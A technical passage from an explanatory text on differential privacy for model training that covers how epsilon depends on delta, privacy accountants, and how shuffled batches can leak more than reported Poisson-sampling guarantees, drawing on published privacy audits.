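The first term shows that the privacy loss exceeds 4.38 with probability 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, about five times δ. Most of those outcomes exceed it only slightly. The probability of a loss above 8.76, twice that value, is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, although the (ε, δ) pair alone guarantees only that this probability is at most about 10⁻⁵. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a true member was in the training data becomes more than 99% sure in about two of every 100,000 runs, and more than 99.99% sure in about one or two of every 10¹⁸.

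A smaller δ requires a larger ε for the same noise. At ε = 6.17,

δ = Φ(−5.67) − e^6.17 · Φ(−6.67)
≈ 7.14 × 10⁻⁹ − 6.11 × 10⁻⁹
≈ 10⁻⁹.

The developer can therefore report ε ≈ 4.4 or ε ≈ 6.2, and both are correct.

Now consider an attacker with an FPR of 1%. From the pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) alone, the cap on the TPR is

e^4.38 × 0.01 + 0.00001 ≈ 80%.

The full curve can be computed from the attacker's single number. To wrongly accuse only 1% of non-members, the attacker must answer "member" only when the number is above 2.326. A member's number is centred on 1, so it must land 1.326 above its mean, which happens with probability Φ(−1.326), or 9.2%. No attack on this procedure can do better at that FPR, so the (ε, δ) pair makes the possible leakage look almost nine times as large as it is.

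Repeating the calculation for other values of δ gives the following figures for the same procedure.

| δ | ε | Largest TPR at 1% FPR, from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.83 | 9.2% |
| 10⁻³ | 3.14 | 23% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 | 80% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.35 | 99.5% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.17 | 99.8% |

A smaller, more cautious δ makes the cap at this FPR looser, because each pair is exact only at particular points on the curve. The pair (4.38, 10⁻⁵) is exact only at an FPR of about one in two million, where the best attack catches about one member in 19,000, and at a mirror-image point with a very high FPR. The pair in the first row is exact at an FPR of 1%, but reporting it alone would be irresponsible because, with 10,000 records, δ = 0.03 would also permit a program that publishes 300 of them.

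### Comparing guarantees with different deltas

Because ε depends on δ, a model with a smaller reported ε can be less private than one with a larger ε. Gomez and colleagues compare two procedures that add Gaussian noise, one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ and the other with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their values of μ are 1.26 and 1.31, respectively. A smaller μ gives a lower cap on the TPR at every FPR between 0 and 1, so the first procedure is more private despite its larger ε. At an FPR of 1%, the best attack has a TPR of 14.3% against the first procedure and 15.5% against the second. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the first procedure has an ε of about 5.7, compared with 6 for the second.

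This can easily happen by accident when developers choose δ based on the size of their dataset. A developer with a million records normally uses a smaller δ than one with a thousand, and so reports a larger ε for the same μ.

Terada and colleagues observe that developers can also choose a δ that yields a smaller ε, because no absolute criterion determines which values of δ are negligible. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on 300 conversations and the procedure has μ = 1. With δ = 10⁻³, which is below 1/300, the clinic can report ε = 3.1. With δ = 10⁻⁹, it would report ε = 6.2. Both reports are true and the patients have the same protection in each case, but a reader who looks only at ε would think the clinic had made its training much more private. Terada and colleagues show that ε changes even between values of δ that most people would call tiny. For one Gaussian mechanism, ε is 3.31 at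 δ = 10⁻⁶ and 5.43 at δ = 10⁻¹⁴.

Restating both guarantees at the same δ removes this problem for procedures with Gaussian trade-off curves, because a larger μ then always means a larger ε. For example, Bhujel's versions of the medical chatbot all use δ = 10⁻⁵, which makes their ε values much easier to compare. Gomez and colleagues want developers to report μ instead, partly because μ values can be compared without matching δ.

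Even a common δ may not show which of two procedures is more private if their curves have different shapes. Terada and colleagues compare Gaussian noise with Laplace noise of equal variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The Laplace procedure satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0, and the Gaussian one has ε = 4.49 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At an FPR of 1%, Laplace noise protects better: the best attack has a TPR of 2.7%, compared with 5.3% for Gaussian noise. At an FPR of 25%, Gaussian noise protects better, with a TPR of 51% compared with 63% for Laplace. Neither is more private at every FPR, so no single number can rank them for every kind of attacker.

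Even within the family of methods used to train models, procedures with the same ε and δ can give different protection. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) plots several procedures that combine random sampling with Gaussian noise, all tuned to satisfy ε = 2 at δ = 0.08. Their privacy profiles differ substantially away from that point, and so does the advantage they allow an attacker. The paper examines training schemes that let each person choose an ε. The software meets those choices by adjusting how often it samples each record while keeping the average batch size fixed, so if many people ask for strong protection, it has to sample everyone else's records more often. Each person still has the promised ε at the chosen δ, but the rest of their trade-off curve depends on what others chose. Kaiser and colleagues found that colluding participants could exploit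 this to make a target easier to identify as a member, and their attacks succeeded against 62% of the people they targeted without violating anyone's formal guarantee.

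## How the noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps produce epsilon

A privacy accountant computes ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. It calculates how much one step can reveal about a record, adjusts for the record usually being absent from the batch, and adds up the losses over all the steps.

### The loss from one noisy step

Suppose first that every record is in every batch. The attacker sees the noisy sum of gradients and, in the worst case, knows every other record, so they can subtract the other gradients. This leaves either noise alone or noise plus the target's clipped gradient, whose length is at most C. Only the component along that gradient helps to tell the two cases apart, so the update reduces to a single number x. In units of C, x is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and its mean is 0 if the record is absent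 and 1 if it is present. This is Gaussian DP with μ = 1/σ.

The privacy loss for a given x is (x − ½)/σ². *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) shows that this loss is normally distributed. When the record is present, the loss has mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². The mean loss is 0.5 at σ = 1 and 2 at σ = 0.5, which is a lot for one step out of thousands.

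### Why random batches reduce the loss

With Poisson sampling, the record enters each batch only with probability q, and the attacker doesn't know which batches those are. If the record is in the dataset, x is centred on 1 with probability q and on 0 otherwise. The privacy loss becomes

L(x) = ln(1 − q + q · e^((x − ½)/σ²)).

With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, sampling reduces the loss at x = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.0065, because a value of 1 could easily have come from a batch without the record. Researchers call this reduction "amplification by sampling."

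Amplification weakens when there is little noise. Suppose the record is in the batch and x lands two standard deviations above its centre. At σ = 1 the privacy loss is 0.11, but at σ = 0.5 it is 1.6, which multiplies the odds of membership by five in a single step. With so little noise, the attacker can sometimes recognise the record's gradient in the update even though the batch is secret.

Smaller batches cannot fully replace noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a limit for one pass over shuffled data split into M batches. If the noise multiplier σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), some attack achieves a true positive rate (TPR) far above its false positive rate (FPR). For M = 1,000, the threshold is σ = 0.27, and below it some attack achieves a gap of at least 0.45 between TPR and FPR. Using a million batches lowers the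 threshold only to 0.19. The same limit holds for Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

### Adding up the steps

The attacker in this analysis sees all T updates, and so has T values of x. Probabilities multiply across steps, so privacy losses, which are logarithms, add. They still add even though each step starts from weights that depend on earlier steps, because the worst-case loss for one step holds whatever the current weights are. Without sampling, the total loss is a sum of normal variables, and T steps satisfy Gaussian DP with exactly μ = √T/σ, so taking four times as many steps doubles μ.

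With sampling, the privacy loss from each step is no longer normally distributed, and the total has no simple exact formula. The crudest approach is to give each step its own (ε, δ) pair and add the pairs, so ε grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. A better theorem makes ε grow roughly with √T when each step's ε is small. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) points out that both methods lose information, because a Gaussian step satisfies a whole range of pairs and using any single one gives a worse total than necessary.

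The accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced with DP-SGD, known as the moments accountant, tracks averages of the privacy loss instead. Its modern form uses Rényi divergence. For an order a above 1, this is

(1/(a − 1)) · ln(average of R^a),

where R = e^L is the likelihood ratio and the average runs over outcomes without the record. These divergences add up exactly across steps, and the software converts the total to (ε, δ) at the end, choosing the order that gives the smallest ε. For q = 0.01, σ = 1, T = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best order is about 8. The total divergence is 0.89 and the conversion adds 1.21, so ε is about 2.1.

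This is a valid but loose upper bound. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls the moments accountant's translation to (ε, δ) "necessarily lossy", and Gomez and colleagues note that later work proved that any conversion from Rényi divergences is lossy.

Numerical accountants avoid the conversion by working with the full distribution of the privacy loss. They round the losses from one step to a fine grid, combine T copies of the distribution using the fast Fourier transform, and compute δ(ε) from the result. The only errors come from the grid and from cutting off extreme values, and both can be bounded. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) used this method to obtain strict lower and upper bounds for Gaussian noise with random sampling. Gopi and colleagues made it much faster. In their test,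 with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the two bounds almost coincide, while the Rényi accountant gives a considerably larger ε. *Connect the Dots* (2022) refines the rounding, and Gomez and colleagues recommend its method.

Attacks provide separate evidence that these totals are close to exact. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) reports that attackers in earlier tests reached the accountant's bound when they could see every intermediate model, so better mathematics could not lower ε for that attacker. But the calculation is exact only for the procedure it models, which differs from shuffling the data into batches, as some developers do.

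### A formula for rough estimates

A simple approximation shows how the three settings interact:

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

This approximation comes from the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent quantities is close to normal. If the record is absent, the likelihood ratio from one step has mean 1 and variance q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). The privacy loss is the log of this ratio, and when it is small it has about the same variance. Multiplying that variance by T gives the variance of the total privacy loss over T steps, which equals μ² for a Gaussian trade-off curve.

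For q = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the formula gives the following values. The last two columns treat the trade-off curve as exactly Gaussian.

| σ | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Largest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 50% |

Here, halving σ multiplies μ by more than five, because the exponential term grows rapidly once σ falls below 1. Without sampling, it would only double μ. μ is proportional to the sampling rate, so doubling the batch size doubles μ if the number of steps stays the same. The number of steps matters least, because μ grows only with its square root. Gopi and colleagues estimate that if tighter accounting cuts ε from 2 to 1, a developer can train for four times as many passes over the data within the same privacy budget.

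The Gaussian approximation understates ε, so developers should not publish a value based on it. At σ = 1 it gives ε = 1.6, the Rényi accountant gives 2.1, and the correct value lies between them. Gopi and colleagues also found that the approximation significantly understated ε in their test at σ = 0.8. The central limit theorem requires each step to contribute little to the total privacy loss, but at small σ a few steps can contribute most of it. An ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ has to account for these rare large losses, and a normal curve gives them too little probability.

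### Why the noise multiplier alone says little

The image classifier that Gomez and colleagues analysed used σ = 9.4, far more noise than any row of the table. It trained for 2,000 steps with an expected batch of 16,384 images out of 50,000, so q was 0.33. If every image had been in every batch, μ would have been √2000/9.4, or 4.76. With sampling, the formula gives

μ ≈ 0.328 × √(2000 × (e^(1/88.4) − 1)) ≈ 1.56.

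The numerical accountant gives 1.57. The approximation works well here because σ is large and each step contributes little. This run is much less private than the one in the first row of the table, even though σ was only 1 there and μ was 0.41. Each image was in about 655 batches on average, compared with 10 for a record in the table.

For this run, the full curve caps the TPR at 61% at an FPR of 10%, while the single (ε, δ) pair allows 99.95%. The looser cap comes from ε ≈ 7.5, the value that μ = 1.57 gives at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is slightly below the published target of 8. At that ε, the mirror-image limit allows a TPR of 1 − 0.9 × e^(−7.5).

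Because ε depends on q and T as well as σ, developers choose the batch size and number of steps first, then solve for the σ that meets their target ε. This σ is easy to find because ε falls steadily as σ rises. For example, a clinic with 10,000 conversations might want ten passes over its data and μ = 1, which corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Batch size | q | Steps | σ required | Noise in the average gradient |
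|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.0065 C |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.20 | 0.0012 C |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.0003 C |

The first two values of σ come from the approximation, and a proper accountant would give somewhat larger ones. Larger batches need a larger σ, but each step divides the noise by the batch size. The average gradient in the last row is about twenty times less noisy than in the first, although the model gets only ten updates instead of a thousand. Developers often find this trade-off worthwhile, and they currently favour large batches for large models.

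### Same pair, different risk

Choosing σ for each candidate run to meet the same (ε, δ) target makes the runs match at that pair, but their trade-off curves can differ everywhere else. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) measured the effect of these differences in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, using an attack that tries to identify the contents of a training record. The attacker knows all the other records, sees every noisy update and has a shortlist of ten images, one of which was in the training data, so a blind guess succeeds 10% of the time.

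All the runs took 100 steps and satisfied (4, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. With q = 0.01, no attack could pick the right image more than about 20% of the time, and the best attack tested did so about 15% of the time. With q = 0.99, the bound was about 35% and the best attack reached 32%. Hayes and colleagues derive these bounds from the trade-off curve. With ten equally likely candidates, the bound equals the highest TPR any membership attack can achieve at an FPR of 10%. At that FPR, a membership attack on a patient in the run with q = 0.99 could therefore have nearly twice the TPR, even though the reported guarantee is the same.

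An (ε, δ) pair with δ = 10⁻⁵ mostly constrains rare outcomes. At a sampling rate of q = 0.01, a record has a 37% chance of never entering any of the 100 batches, and then the model reveals nothing about it. The run needs little noise to meet the target, so its leakage is concentrated in the unlucky cases where the record's gradient stands out. At q = 0.99, the record is in almost every batch, so the run needs far more noise and leaks a moderate amount nearly every time.

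Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, introduced the Δ-divergence to measure such differences. For trade-off curves f and g, the Δ-divergence from the first run to the second is the smallest κ ≥ 0 for which

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ g(α) at every false positive rate α.

The Δ-divergence is how far the first curve must move down and to the left before it lies nowhere above the second. For an attacker who guesses as well as possible, it is also the largest amount, over all prior beliefs about membership, by which choosing the second run instead of the first reduces the chance of error. It is zero if the second run is at least as private everywhere. Its maximum is 0.5, when the first run reveals nothing and the second reveals everything.

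Kaissis and colleagues compared a run with sampling rate q = 0.01, T = 500 steps and noise multiplier σ = 0.54 against runs with sampling rates from 0.04 to 0.9 and between 534 and 1,500 steps. They adjusted σ each time to keep (ε, δ) at (8, 10⁻⁵). The Δ-divergence from the first run rose with σ, q and T, most strongly with q, and reached about 0.12. So for some prior, an attacker's chance of error could be about 12 percentage points lower under the same reported guarantee.

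They then applied the measure to the settings from Hayes and colleagues. The reconstruction bound rose almost linearly with the Δ-divergence, from about 20% to 35% as the divergence increased from 0 to 0.12. Hayes's attacks came close to the bounds, so the success rates attackers can achieve also differ between these settings, at least for an attacker who sees every update.

The choice of σ and T can also affect accuracy. In an earlier study of seven image classifiers, all trained at (8, 10⁻⁵) but with different combinations of σ and T, accuracy was highest at σ = 3. Kaissis and colleagues showed that the runs with σ above 3 were both less accurate and more vulnerable, relative to a baseline at σ = 2. Comparing ε values would not have revealed the greater vulnerability, because ε was 8 for every run.

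These gaps shrink when all the runs have nearly Gaussian curves, because a single parameter, μ, then determines each run's whole curve. Kaissis and colleagues compared a run of 1.4 million steps at σ = 2 with one of 3.4 million steps at σ = 3, both with q = 0.0009. The approximation gives μ ≈ 0.57 for each, and the Δ-divergence from the first to the second was only 0.0008. Fine-tuning on a small private dataset takes far fewer steps, but its curve can still be nearly Gaussian. Gomez and colleagues found that a Gaussian curve fits to within a Δ-divergence of 0.01 whenever σ is at least 2 and T is at least 400. The clinic's run with batches of 100 has enough steps to meet these conditions, but its σ is too low.

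### If the attacker sees only the final model

Every ε so far is calculated for an attacker who sees all T updates, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model normally gets only the final weights. The standard analysis assumes the extra access because the theory for the final model alone is limited, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025). The published ε still applies to the final weights, since they are computed from the updates, but it may overstate how much they reveal.

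*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proves that for convex losses, which have a single valley, the privacy loss stops growing after roughly nD/(Lη) steps. Here n is the number of records, D the diameter of the region that training keeps the weights inside, L the maximum gradient length and η the learning rate. The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. Two runs that differ in one record can never be more than D apart, and a small enough gradient step on a convex loss doesn't push them further apart, so the noise from later steps gradually hides the difference left by earlier ones.

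With 10,000 records, D = 1, L = 1 and η = 0.1, that takes on the order of 100,000 steps, so a run of a thousand steps would gain little from the theorem. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as a quadratic bowl, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys and ridges. Two runs that start close together on opposite sides of a ridge can move apart, so later training may amplify a record's influence instead of hiding it. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gave the first privacy bound that stops growing for a variant of noisy training on non-convex losses. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved such a bound for training that keeps the weights in a bounded region, if the gradient doesn't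 change too abruptly. Their bound takes longer to level off than the convex bound and settles at a higher value. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also obtains a finite limit, but it grows with the square of D, while the convex bound grows in proportion to D. Ordinary DP-SGD does not confine the weights to a bounded region, and Cebere and colleagues consider doing so unrealistic for large networks.

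Hiding the intermediate updates does not lower ε for every loss, so any claim of a smaller ε has to rely on some property of the actual loss. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss whose gradient checks each update for signs of the target record and stores the running result in the weights. The final model then reveals as much as the full sequence of updates, and an attack on it matched the accountant's bound. This is compatible with Chien and Li's theorem because Annamalai does not restrict the loss or the weights. Nobody would train a language model with this loss, so the example is weak evidence about typical leakage.

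Cebere and colleagues studied when hiding updates might help in practice. Their attacker chooses the target's gradients before training and sees only the final model. When the target contributed a gradient at every step, the attack reached the accountant's bound, so hiding the updates gave no protection. When the target contributed only at some steps, the attack reached the bound only if the attacker could also design the loss and the batches were large relative to the noise. With smaller batches, the attack fell short of the bound, which Cebere and colleagues interpret as strong evidence that hiding updates helps, though less than for convex losses. But evidence from an attack cannot lower a proven bound, so a developer who releases only the final fine-tuned model still has to report the ε for all T updates.

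## Accounting for random sampling while training on shuffled data

An accountant's ε applies only if the training code forms batches by the method used in the ε calculation. For DP-SGD, that method is usually Poisson sampling, which draws every record independently. Ordinary training software instead shuffles the dataset once per epoch (one pass over the data) and splits it into batches of equal size. Many developers train this way and then report the ε for Poisson sampling.

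The practice dates back to the introduction of DP-SGD in 2016, when Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled and divided the records for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers still shuffle. Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, and some machine-learning software has to recompile the training program whenever the size changes. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026) adds that Poisson sampling leaves out about 37% of the records in a typical epoch.

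### How other records can reveal the target's batch

Suppose a developer shuffles six records into three batches of two. Five are ordinary records, and the sixth is either the target or a blank whose gradient is always zero. For simplicity, each ordinary record has a gradient of −1 and the target has a gradient of +1. Before noise, the batch sums are −2, −2 and 0 in some order with the target, and −2, −2 and −1 with the blank. In both cases, one sum differs from the other two, which reveals the batch containing the sixth record even though the shuffle should hide it. The attacker then only has to tell whether that batch's sum is 0 or −1.

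Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/3, the five ordinary records enter batches independently of the target, so an attacker who knew which batches contained those five would learn nothing about which contained the target. The target also has a 30% chance of missing all three batches. With shuffling, the target appears exactly once, and an attacker who can tell which batches contain the other five can work out the target's batch, because only one place is left.

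Noise makes the unusual sum harder to spot, so the extra leakage depends on σ and the number of batches. Chua and colleagues measured it for a general procedure called adaptive batch linear queries. At each step, the procedure assigns every record in the batch a vector of length at most 1 and releases the sum of the vectors with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The vectors can depend on everything released so far. DP-SGD is the special case in which the vectors are clipped gradients, so any guarantee for the general procedure also covers DP-SGD.

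They compared three ways of forming batches over one epoch: a fixed order, a random shuffle and Poisson sampling. They used existing accountants for Poisson sampling. For shuffling, they proved a lower bound on ε using a larger version of the example above, with every ordinary record at −1 and the target at +1.

With 10,000 batches, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. A fixed order gives about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no protection. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling, so the ratio is still large but the absolute gap is much smaller. At σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, δ is below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Poisson sampling but at least 0.226 for shuffling.

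The proof uses attacks based only on the largest noisy sum. Measured relative to an ordinary batch, the unusual batch's sum is centred on 2 if the target is present and on 1 if it is absent. Suppose σ = 0.5, there are 10,000 batches, and the attacker answers "member" if any sum exceeds 2.5. The true positive rate (TPR) is 16% and the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.42%. At that FPR, an ε of 1.96 would allow a TPR of at most 3.0%.

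For large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling, which can by chance put the same record in many batches. Reporting the Poisson figure is cautious there, but the examples above show that it can severely understate ε in the range that developers report. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the lower bound to several epochs and still found large gaps, even when the software reshuffles the data before each epoch.

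### Measured leakage from shuffled training

Annamalai and colleagues tested shuffled training with three attackers of increasing strength. All three see every noisy update and choose the target's gradient.

- The "Natural" attacker controls no other gradient.
- The "Partially-Informed" attacker also sets the gradient of the last record in each batch that does not contain the target or its blank replacement. Pointing these gradients in the opposite direction to the target's makes the target's batch easier to find.
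- The "Worst-Case" attacker sets every gradient in the dataset, as in the example with six records.

The researchers converted each attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence. They trained a small classifier on 10,000 images of T-shirts and trousers, with enough noise for ε = 1 under Poisson sampling. With batches of 100, the Partially-Informed attacker's error rates implied an ε of at least 3.46. For claimed values of 2 and 4, the bounds at that batch size were 4.66 and 5.78. With batches of 1,000 and a claimed ε of 1, the bound was 0.96, which does not contradict the claim. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that many more training runs would reveal larger gaps with batches of 1,000.

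Annamalai and colleagues also ran the Worst-Case attack on 101 combinations of noise, steps and epochs from two published projects, without retraining the models. De and colleagues trained image classifiers and stated that they shuffled their data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling. Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models. Their paper didn't mention shuffling, but their code used PyTorch's standard data loader, which Annamalai and colleagues report shuffles the dataset. About two-thirds of the combinations showed a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

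| Dataset | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

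The language models have the largest gaps, up to 4.25 times the claimed ε. Annamalai and colleagues attribute this to their low noise multipliers, which the developers had chosen to improve performance.

Two faulty ways of shuffling leaked even more. Some software shuffles only within a small buffer because shuffling the whole dataset would take too much memory. With a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, the audit measured an ε of 0.29 for a claimed 0.1. Other code divides the data into batches first and then shuffles the order of the batches, so each record is always grouped with the same others. If neighbouring records in the file are alike, their batch is easy to recognise. With this error, the measured ε was 1.00 for the same claimed 0.1, compared with 0.09 for proper shuffling. Annamalai and colleagues found the second error in about 290 files of public code for ordinary, non-private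 training, compared with about 10,800 files that shuffled before batching. These counts show that the mistake is easy to make, but they don't measure how often it occurs in private training.

### Does the gap matter for real models?

Developers who shuffle can point out that these attackers are unrealistically strong. A stranger who downloads a model has not seen every update or chosen other people's gradients. The Natural attacker, though stronger than that stranger, never measured an ε above the claimed value. In real data, the other gradients mostly have little component along the target's gradient, so they don't mark the batches where the target's gradient is missing. The attacker has to find one raised value among many values near zero, which is much harder than telling a 2 from a 1.

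Large batches also narrow the gap. If every batch contains the whole dataset, all these sampling methods are identical. The CIFAR-10 run, with 11 steps per epoch and σ = 3, had a measured ε 2% above the claim. Fine-tuning often uses large batches, so many fine-tuned models may have small gaps, but the fine-tuning runs on the four text datasets in the table had between 117 and 781 steps per epoch.

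Annamalai and colleagues answer that differential privacy should hold in all training settings and against the strongest attackers. This is a good answer to anyone who publishes ε as a guarantee, because the Natural attacker's failure does not rule out better attacks. A developer could try to prove a smaller ε for attackers who cannot influence other records, but that would be a different guarantee with its own assumptions, and the accountant's figure for Poisson sampling does not prove it. The developer could fairly claim that shuffled training resisted the attacks tested so far, which is not a guarantee.

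### Making Poisson sampling practical

The most direct fix is to train with the sampling assumed in the privacy accounting. *Scalable DP-SGD* handles varying batch sizes by setting a maximum size B. The software pads smaller batches with blank records and randomly discards records from larger ones. It assigns records to batches across many machines in parallel, which avoids random access to a dataset too large for memory.

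Padding does not affect privacy, because blank records have zero gradients. Discarding records does. If a batch is over the limit, removing one person's record can let a previously discarded record back in, so the sum changes by two gradients instead of one. *Scalable DP-SGD* covers this by adding

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds B]

to δ, where T is the number of steps. The paper suggests choosing B so that this addition is at most a hundred-thousandth of δ. For a clinic with 10,000 conversations, an average batch of 100, 1,000 steps, ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this means a limit of about 190. Nearly half of each padded batch would then be blank. The waste is much smaller for large batches, whose sizes vary less in proportion to their average.

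In tests on a dataset of 46 million advertisements, with ε = 5 and average batches of 1,024 to 262,144 records, Poisson sampling with a maximum batch size produced models about as accurate as shuffling did at the same σ. Poisson sampling was more accurate when each method used the noise it needed for the same ε, with an optimistic estimate of the noise shuffling needs. In a separate test with batches of 65,536, shuffling was slightly better at high ε, where it needs less noise.

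Later work reduces the wasted computation. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, gives a sharper bound that does not add the full probability of overflow to δ. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, add a random number of blank records to each batch before truncating it to the required size. Removing a real record then has the same effect as replacing it with another blank, so the sum changes by only one gradient. In their tests, this used less of the privacy budget than Ganesh's method for the same share of real records per batch.

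The extra blanks also help when people's own devices send in the gradients. The usual analysis of Poisson sampling assumes that nobody sees the batch sizes, but a server can count the messages it receives. Random blanks keep that count from revealing how many real records took part. In the multi-epoch settings that Feldman and colleagues tested, hiding the counts added less than 1% to the privacy loss once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For an average batch of 100, that is about 10 blanks.

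### Giving each record its own random place

A smaller change to shuffled training can restore most of the missing protection. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) assign each record independently to one randomly chosen batch per epoch. Every record still appears exactly once per epoch, but batch sizes vary, so knowing which batches contain the other records no longer reveals which one contains the target. A developer can implement this by shuffling the data as usual and cutting the list into batches whose sizes are drawn from the distribution that independent assignment would produce.

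In the earlier attack, with 10,000 batches and σ = 0.5, the target now raises one sum from 0 to 1, and no sum rises if the target is absent. An attacker who answers "member" when any sum exceeds 2.5 has a TPR of 0.42% and an FPR of 0.29%, compared with 16% and 0.42% under shuffling. Since the target appears exactly once in both cases, the difference in leakage comes from the dependence between records.

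Chua and colleagues prove that balls-and-bins sampling is at least as private as shuffling at every ε. In their tests on two advertising datasets, it also gave similar accuracy to shuffling at the same σ. Neither balls-and-bins nor Poisson sampling is always more private, but they found balls-and-bins similar or better in most practical settings they examined. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) found that the two gave similar improvements for DP-SGD at small ε, but that Poisson sampling did substantially better at larger ε. One likely reason is that this version of balls-and-bins reuses the same batches in every epoch, so an attacker can combine evidence from all epochs about which batch an example was assigned to.

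Random allocation generalises the idea by placing each record in a random set of k out of t steps. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls it the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling, and reports that recent analyses find its privacy close to that of Poisson sampling with q = k/t.

The main difficulty used to be the accounting. One record's steps are no longer independent, so an accountant cannot just add up separate privacy losses. Chua and colleagues estimated δ by simulation, which gives a bound that holds only with high probability. Schuchardt and Kalinin note that in an earlier simulation method for training with correlated noise, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to δ. Verifying a δ of 10⁻⁸ therefore takes 100,000 times as many samples as verifying 10⁻³. Schuchardt and Kalinin replaced the simulation with calculations that give definite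 bounds, and they credit Feldman and Shenfeld, and Dong and colleagues, with doing the same for ordinary DP-SGD. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the whole trade-off curve, and *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) gives a faster numerical accountant. These advances make random allocation a practical choice for new training runs.

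### Accounting for the shuffle itself

These samplers don't help a developer who has already trained on shuffled data. The developer can still report a valid ε by calculating it as if the records had been processed in a fixed order, because shuffling is never less private than that. Training in a fixed order for E epochs satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = √E/σ, whatever the batch size. The next table applies this formula to the clinic's three options for ten epochs, which were all chosen to give ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under Poisson sampling.

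| Batch size | σ | Approximate ε with Poisson sampling | ε that holds for any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 4.4 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.16 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The figures in the last column are upper bounds, so the true ε for shuffling may be lower. But a clinic that shuffled its data into batches of 100 could not justify reporting ε = 4.4. To guarantee that value using the fixed-order bound, it would have to retrain with σ = 3.16, nearly five times the noise.

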